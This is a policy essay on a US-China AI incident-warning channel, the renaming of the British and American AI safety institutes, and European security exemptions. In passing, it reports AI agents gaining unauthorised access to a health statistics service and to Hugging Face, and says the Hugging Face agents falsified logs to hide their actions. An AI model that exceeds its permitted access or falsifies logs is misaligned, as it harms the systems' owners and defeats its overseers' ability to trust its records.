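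Both armed forces have reasons to interpret the wording loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than an enemy. He said that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Liao wants the two countries to work through concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war. This would be a sensible task for the dialogue because officials could do it without describing any real weapon.

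### Whether the November dialogue took place

The AI dialogue is separate from the presidents' meetings. On 21 November, Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set the next session for 27 November. No other outlet seems to have given that date, and no public account of a session that day has emerged. Officials may have met privately, or they may count their conversations in Shenzhen, where Bessent had said in September they would meet, as the promised exchange. Five days after the summit, however, Abiri's essay still described the dialogue as due that month.

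Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The known agenda is mostly trade, including tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the truce. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. Setting a date for the next session and naming an office to run the channel would be modest results, but more useful than another statement about human control.

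### What an incident channel needs

Most of the work of an incident channel happens before anyone sends a message. If an AI agent at an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, the company would have to notice and tell the US government. Officials would then have to decide whether the case was serious enough to report to China and, if so, reach someone in Beijing who understood the message. That person would have to reply so that the Americans knew China had received the warning and wasn't preparing to retaliate.

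| Part | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting | Developers quickly tell their own government about serious incidents | Some duties in Chinese regulations; no joint standard |
| Threshold | Both governments agree which incidents to report | None published |
| Contact point | A named office with technical staff on call | None announced |
| Duty to answer | The recipient acknowledges the warning and replies within a set time | None published |

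The United States and China have publicly agreed to build a channel but have not said how it will work. They may have settled some of those details in private.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the American broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. He thinks the channel would also need its own technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes, and that the likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

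These two thresholds can lead to opposite decisions about the same incident. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to warn Beijing under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold would mean more embarrassing messages but also give the staff practice. Under a high threshold, staff who had never spoken to each other might have to exchange their first real message during a disaster.

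Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. For accidents, the developer's home government usually has the best information. For an attack by criminals, either government might know more. If one of the two governments is the attacker, the other can't rely on the channel for honest warnings. Sisson adds that both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

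### What a warning is worth

The main danger the channel addresses is that one country could mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice or a common understanding of how to respond. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy also worries that one power could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

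An invented example shows how much a warning could help. Chinese defenders trace a break-in to an American AI model and initially put the chance of an accident at 30%. They believe that Washington would send a warning after 80% of accidents, and that it would send a false one as cover for 10% of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, they should revise their estimate:

chance of an accident = (0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 77%

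After the warning, the defenders think an accident is more likely than an attack. But if they think Washington would send a false warning with 60% of its attacks, the same message raises their estimate of the chance of an accident only to 36%. A sender can make a warning more credible by including details the recipient can check, such as the time of entry and the addresses the agent used. Those details might also reveal how the model got in, which is perhaps why Triolo says the channel's durability depends on how it protects sensitive information.

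Silence also becomes informative once a channel exists. With the original figures, if no warning comes, the chance of an accident falls from 30% to about 9%:

(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 9%

A channel could make a crisis worse if the sender is slow, because the other side would take the delay as a sign of guilt. Fast domestic reporting is therefore essential. The Australian break-in happened in June, but officials did not disclose it until September. Even an honest company may need time to learn what happened, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters account that VOA cites.

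### A channel for two, without general rules

At the same APEC summit where his officials promoted the dialogue, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" SI, though he called for care with the technology's "bad elements". Frudd reports that Trump later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He seems to object mainly to an outside authority over American companies, which a warning line doesn't create.

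Washington also tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met. The new rule restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, including access by Chinese organisations that rent computing power from overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore writing restrictions on China while he prepared to discuss safety with China.

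He told CNBC that the race and the military understanding were "two very different" matters, and that American developers had to stay at the frontier because they were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This security framing favours a warning line over general rules. If the American lead is itself a defence, any rule that slows American companies weakens the country, even if it slows everyone else too. A warning line preserves the lead while lowering the risk of an accidental war with the one rival capable of fighting it.

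Governments that worry about a rival gaining more than they do also have reason to prefer accident warnings to general rules, because a warning teaches the rival little. Two governments can also keep the details of a warning arrangement secret, whereas a general rule has to be public for companies to follow it.

Security framing isn't the only possible explanation. Ordinary rivalry between nuclear powers can also produce a channel, as it did when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Trump's dislike of regulation could explain the rest. He spoke at APEC about protecting the technology's potential and told Fox News that he would reject rules that might "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The security frame is clearest in Bessent's argument that the US lead protects the country, which links the chip controls to the case against slowing down.

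On 16 November, China's foreign ministry responded to an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains by rejecting "closed and exclusive small circles" (China News Service's *外交部* (2026)). That objection is in tension with China's own channel with the United States, which has only two members. Nothing in the published texts would require either government to warn a third country, such as Australia, about an accident in the United States or China.

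The chip dispute could still damage the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander advise limiting the dialogue to an exchange of technical practice and keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. That is harder when the same two officials handle both trade and AI. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, said farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The presidents met despite the new controls, which is mildly encouraging. If the controls turn out to have delayed the November session, that would be stronger evidence that the dispute is harming the talks.

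Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up and so has little reason to accept limits. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also has modest hopes, and calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson is a little more optimistic, because she thinks even a small agreement could support later ones.

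A channel may need less goodwill than McGuire's argument implies, because China wouldn't have to stop catching up. But each government would have to admit an accident to a rival within hours, which may be nearly as hard.

### How to tell whether the channel works

The easiest test is a drill. The governments could agree on an imaginary incident, then one could send a warning at an unannounced hour and record how long the other takes to answer. They could publish the response time without revealing anything about their models. A drill would show whether the contact point exists and whether its staff can recognise a serious case, but not whether their superiors would let them answer in a real crisis.

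In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A reply during the next dispute over chips or Taiwan would therefore be better evidence that China will keep communicating when relations are tense than many replies during a calm period.

The best evidence would be a warning that embarrasses the sender and concerns an accident the other country had not yet discovered. A government gains little from reporting a break-in that its rival has already traced. The public might never hear of such a warning, so the two governments could publish a yearly count of warnings and replies without details.

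Researchers could compare the count with incidents that companies later disclose. Suppose five accidents that spread from one country to the other came to light in a year. If the governments had exchanged timely warnings about four of them, the channel would be working. A count of zero would mean that the companies had not reported the accidents, the threshold was too high, or officials had known and chosen not to call.

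## How the security frame has changed institutions and norms

Some critics of security framing worry more about which harms governments no longer discuss than about which governments cooperate on AI. They argue that the frame leads governments to drop bias, rights and employment from the agenda, make decisions in secret, and let armed forces use AI that would fail ordinary safety checks. The British and American safety institutes are a good test of these claims because both changed their names in 2025 and have a record from before and after the change.

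### The critics' case

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and would not focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, was "deeply concerned", according to LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said the government risked neglecting harms it had promised to tackle through the institute, and that it was unclear who else would deal with them. LBC cites earlier scandals over biased systems, including one in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm. That case involved no hostile actor, so an institute that looks for attackers would have had no reason to examine the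 system.

UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reports that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also called the rebrand "disappointing".

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, is more concerned with military use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed early methods for deciding how much risk from nuclear plants the public should accept. He proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the risk people accept in daily life. He thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risk and leave others to decide whether it is acceptable.

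Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations cite an arms race with China to make rapid military adoption seem necessary, although no legislature has decided how safe the systems must be. They also complain that AI developers use engineering terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" loosely, which can make a system look as if it has passed a stricter check than it has. The promises companies made at the Seoul summit fit part of this account, since each company was to decide for itself what level of risk was intolerable.

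The nuclear comparison is limited because engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve fails, but nobody has similar data on how often AI systems escape human control. A legislature could still set a threshold for errors that testers can count, such as how often a targeting system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the security frame helps companies resist regulation, because it turns a choice among several reasonable policies into a question of national survival. When Amazon advised the White House on AI policy, for example, it argued that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security.

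The critics want different things. Birtwistle wants governments to keep studying bias, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West regard warnings about "existential" risks as part of the problem. Defenders of the renamed institutes often point out that research on loss of control has continued, but that would not satisfy any of these critics.

### What changed at the British institute

In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the same announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

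Both statements could be roughly true if the institute was doing little work on bias by then. It had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, as Kraus points out, so the government did drop a commitment. But before the renaming, Digital Watch had warned that the institute's narrow focus on frontier models could leave too little attention for bias and privacy. Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, had defended the narrow focus, arguing that a single body covering every AI risk would be "like duplicating government itself".

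Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on ways to reduce discrimination. This partly answers Birtwistle, but such a programme has no obvious way to examine a frontier model before its release.

Kyle's letter also asked MPs to consider dangers "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment and control among its research subjects, and it has published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. The risks studied in this work can arise without a foreign enemy or a criminal, so in practice the institute has interpreted "security" fairly broadly.

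The work on crime and defence is a clearer change. The new criminal misuse team studies, among other things, how to stop abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Ministers also began to describe partners differently. In DSIT's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to Parliament from the technology department, Kyle said that success depended on "the democratic world rallying together". That language suits an alliance better than a forum that includes China, although Britain also held its first AI dialogue with China in 2025.

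Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed the possibility that the institute would examine military AI, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government gave her some reason to worry by announcing the renaming together with an agreement, made by a different government unit, to explore uses of Anthropic's models in public services. Kyle, however, described the institute's defence work as assessing what advanced AI can do. No published evidence shows that the institute has approved a military system, and it has no power to reject one.

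### What changed at the American institute

The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. Its tasks, listed in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), are largely about security, though its new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". CAISI was to test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, look for hidden malicious behaviour in rivals' AI systems, and work with the defence department and intelligence agencies.

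Some of this began before Donald Trump returned to office. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce of federal agencies to test AI for national security risks, Digital Watch reports. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, it also worked on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content, partly to counter misinformation. That work is not on the 2025 task list.

One of CAISI's new tasks is to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This directly affects international cooperation, because the EU's AI Office belongs to the same network of institutes and enforces the kind of law that CAISI is instructed to resist. The Office's staff could reasonably wonder whether an American question about their testing methods is technical or an attempt to weaken European rules.

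When the US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission would continue. Later evidence partly supports both views. In March 2026, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed CAISI's focus areas as promoting the use of American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and the secure deployment and protection of American AI. The list did not include loss of control. But according to Transformer, CAISI still tests frontier models, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's alignment work. A partner government that judged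 CAISI only by its stated priorities would probably underestimate its safety work.

| | Britain before February 2025 | Britain afterwards | US before June 2025 | US afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities | Dangers of frontier models, with a pledge to study bias | Weapons, cyber attacks, crime and loss of control | Model testing, safety guidelines, labels for AI-generated content | Cyber and weapons risks, rivals' models, adoption of American AI |
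| Partners at home | Other government departments | Also the Home Office and the defence laboratory | Federal agencies in a national security taskforce | Much the same agencies, including intelligence |
| Published work | Joint reports with the US, testing software | A trends report, studies of persuasion and cyber attacks | Joint reports with Britain, safety guidance | Model assessments until June 2026 |
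| Funding | £100 million to 2030 | About £66 million a year, as reported | $10 million a year | $10 million in 2026, with a large increase proposed |

CAISI also lost influence. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Burns had to leave because he had worked for Anthropic, and that his successor left after three months. CAISI had little involvement when the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models that June, although it seems to have tested one of them days earlier.

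The critics expected security framing to shift decisions to technical experts or security agencies. In this case, according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including business leaders. Starr would have approved of testers leaving the decision to politicians, but he also expected politicians to consider public attitudes and values. The public had little chance to comment on this decision.

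### A neutral name for the network

The institutes' network has also dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to "measurement, evaluation and science". The change is weak evidence of security framing, since the new name doesn't include "security" either. More likely, the members needed words they could all accept, because by then Britain preferred "security", the United States had dropped "safety", and Japan and Singapore still used "safety".

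The name also suits the network's joint exercises, which were already about how to test models. Britain, which had renamed its own institute, still leads or co-leads many of the network's activities, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

A purely technical purpose makes it easier for governments with different politics to stay in the network, but "measurement" doesn't commit them to act on alarming results. The old name didn't either, though it implied that the testers were trying to prevent harm.

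### Whether the label protected money and access

Defenders of the new names argue that treasuries and parliaments fund security more readily than research on social harms. A government that wants to keep its AI testers may therefore do well to call them a security body.

British funding is consistent with this. The original £100 million was meant to last until 2030, according to Digital Watch. A columnist in Mint writes that the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. These two figures fit together if the £240 million covers between three and four years, but they are less certain than the official American ones because they come from a newspaper column.

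The technology department's annual report (DSIT, 2026) puts the institute's technical staff at more than 100. The institute had tested over 30 advanced models, up from 16 in January 2025, and had access agreements with the major developers.

The US institute's funding did not rise after it was renamed CAISI. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress's wording was "up to" that amount, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*.

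The administration then asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a set of official agency slides (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's total funding by 28%, excluding projects added by Congress, so the administration was prioritizing CAISI over NIST's other work. The request's first stated purpose for CAISI was American "technological and marketplace dominance", followed by tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysis of Chinese models. Competition with China therefore probably helped CAISI at least as much as concern about safety did.

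The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding according to Transformer, or more than eight times when calculated from Mint's figures at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

None of this shows that the institutes got funding because of their new names. Models became much more capable in the same period, and Kyle cited their growing abilities in areas relevant to national security when he explained the British change. In Washington, Representative Jay Obernolte wanted to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, and said it would eventually need closer to $100 million. He made that case a day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and a frightening incident like that may build more support for a testing body than a new name does.

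The label's effect on access is also doubtful. Companies first promised Britain early access to their models in 2023, when the institute still had "safety" in its name. In September 2026 they withheld models at Washington's request, although the institute had by then called itself a security body for 19 months. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give it a right to see the models.

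### National security exemptions in European law

The EU's treaties limit what it can offer a security partner. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". That wording has been in force since 2009 and was not drafted for AI.

The EU's AI Office can't promise that French intelligence will share a finding or that the German army will follow a testing rule. The EU already has agreements with the United States and Britain on protecting classified information, but its main difficulty is that the most sensitive information belongs to its member states. A partner that wants this information has to approach national governments one by one, and can share with France but not Hungary.

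EU law can still apply to measures that a government justifies on national security grounds, despite Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that European privacy law applied when Britain required telecommunications companies to hand over bulk data to its intelligence agencies, because the duty fell on private companies, which that law covered.

The AI Act leaves less room for a similar ruling because its exemption is explicit. Article 2(3) protects member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body they assign the work to. It also excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, including systems that private contractors run. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act covers a system that a company sells to both an army and a hospital. It also covers a system built for soldiers once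 a police force adopts it.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with members outside it. Article 3 of its AI convention excludes national defence, which has been outside the Council's remit since its founding in 1949. States also need not apply the convention to other activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights obligations. This condition adds little to the duties states already had, but it makes it harder for them to claim that the exemption lets them do whatever they like.

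Suppose a company develops a system that searches travel records for suspicious patterns.

| Use | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| An airline screens passengers | Covered | States must address the risk, but can choose how |
| The police investigate a robbery | Covered | Covered |
| A spy agency uses a version built only for catching foreign agents | Exempt | The state may choose not to apply it |
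| An army uses a version built only for choosing targets | Exempt | Outside its scope |

The common European rules do not cover uses where a mistake could start a war or put somebody in secret detention. They may also fail to cover the most dangerous version of a model. If a developer removes a model's refusals for a defence ministry, European regulators can examine the commercial version without learning how the ministry's version behaves.

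Critics can fairly say that these exemptions excuse military AI from common scrutiny. The exemptions reflect governments' long-standing wish to control their own armies and spies, and they would exist even if governments did not frame AI as a security issue. The security framing matters when it moves more activities into the exempt category. Governments could show whether this is happening by publishing a yearly count of the AI systems they treat as exempt, without naming them.

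Military organisations can set their own rules, but they have reasons to relax them. In 2023 a NATO board began work on a standard for certifying that AI projects comply with international law. Kraus reports that by 2025 the alliance had a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and that it accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" to move quickly. This resembles the trade-off that Khlaaf and Myers West warned about, although the plan covers procurement in general and doesn't show that any particular AI system went untested.

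Some gaps in European law are unrelated to security. According to Kraus, the Biden administration sought exemptions for private companies when it negotiated the Council of Europe convention. The convention lets each state decide how to deal with the private sector.

### Who gets to read the test results

The two institutes published joint reports in late 2024, and the British institute still publishes much of its work. American practice changed in 2026. In May the commerce department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, though testing continued, according to Transformer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI had no permanent leader, its staff reported to the White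 House, and it had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI kept publishing assessments for about a year after it was renamed, so the new name is unlikely to explain why it stopped. The assessments ended in the same month as the order against foreign access to Anthropic's models, which suggests a wider change in how the White House treated frontier AI.

The rules for government reviews of AI models are private too. In May, Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) described a planned order that would let intelligence and other agencies examine models before release. By August, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for these reviews, and only companies that might take part would know its contents, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

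Companies are another source, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish a document with each major model that describes its abilities and tests. Transformer notes that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may still have found some and kept them within government.

| Material | Who can read it | Who decides |
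|---|---|---|
| British research on released models | Everyone | The institute |
| Weaknesses in an unreleased model | The developer, and the public if the developer includes them | Mainly the developer |
| CAISI assessments since June 2026 | People inside the American government | The administration |
| The American review framework | Companies that may take part | The White House |

The risk of helping someone build a weapon is a good reason to hide testers' methods and a model's dangerous answers, but not to hide which kinds of tests officials ran or that an agreement with Google exists.

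Secrecy can also mislead when it is selective. Suppose an institute tests ten domestic and ten foreign models, and four in each group fail. It publishes all the foreign results but withholds three of the four domestic failures. Readers then see

foreign failure rate: 4 ÷ 10 = 40%

domestic failure rate: 1 ÷ 7 ≈ 14%

Selective publication could make foreign models look almost three times as dangerous, even if every published result were accurate. There is no evidence that CAISI has done this. But its duties include analysing Chinese models and promoting American ones, so foreign partners would have some reason to suspect it if CAISI resumed publishing only some of its results.

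One possible compromise comes from software security, where researchers who find a flaw often give the maker 90 days to fix it before disclosing it publicly. Governments could agree on a similar delay for AI test results and require a named official to explain any extension. Allies would then know roughly when to expect a finding and could more easily notice an unexplained silence.

### Separating the frame from deregulation

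A government could drop work on bias for reasons unrelated to security. Kraus writes that some American Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The White House's 2025 action plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk. Objecting to safety work as left-wing policy is different from disliking regulation in general, and each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

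| Explanation | What should shrink | What should survive or grow |
|---|---|---|
| Security framing | Work on harms without a hostile actor; open publication | Cyber and weapons tests; secrecy |
| Dislike of regulation | Legal duties on companies, whatever the subject | Voluntary testing |
| Objection to "woke AI" | Work on bias, misinformation and climate | Most other safety work |

The American renaming fits the second and third explanations better than the first. When Lutnick announced it, he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised innovators relief from both. The events of 2026 look more like security framing. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes how the administration first removed Biden-era rules on safety reviews and then moved rapidly towards intervention.

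In 2025 companies used security framing to argue against rules, and within about a year, in 2026, officials used it to justify controls. People's worries about discrimination and their jobs carried little weight in either case.

The British case is harder to classify. Opinio Juris argues that Britain was aligning itself with new American priorities, but Kyle wrote in his letter that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. Ministers also wanted economic growth. The new work on fraud and child abuse images could be ordinary crime policy labelled as security.

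A decline in work on bias does not show whether security framing or the objection to "woke AI" caused it, because both predict that decline. Work on problems that are neither a security matter nor a partisan issue, such as medical chatbots that recommend the wrong dose, would be better evidence. If an institute stopped studying such errors while it expanded voluntary cyber tests, security framing would be the more likely cause. If it kept studying them and dropped only bias and misinformation, politics would explain more.

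Researchers could also compare an institute that changed its name, such as Britain's, with one that did not. Japan's institute kept "safety" in its name and, according to Digital Watch, has a remit that includes social effects and disinformation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of the British institute's publications on harms without a hostile actor fell from 20% before 2025 to 6% afterwards, while the Japanese share fell from 24% to 20%. The British share would have fallen by 14 points and the Japanese share by 4, leaving 10 points that a worldwide trend can't explain. Pressure from Washington might still account for those 10 points if it was stronger on Britain than on Japan.

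Internal documents could settle that question. The security explanation gains support if drafts of the February 2025 announcement show that officials dropped bias as a topic because they needed the staff for weapons and cyber tests. It loses support if the drafts mention the new American administration. A president who favours regulation would provide a useful test in the United States. If CAISI's assessments stayed secret under that president too, dislike of regulation could hardly explain the secrecy.
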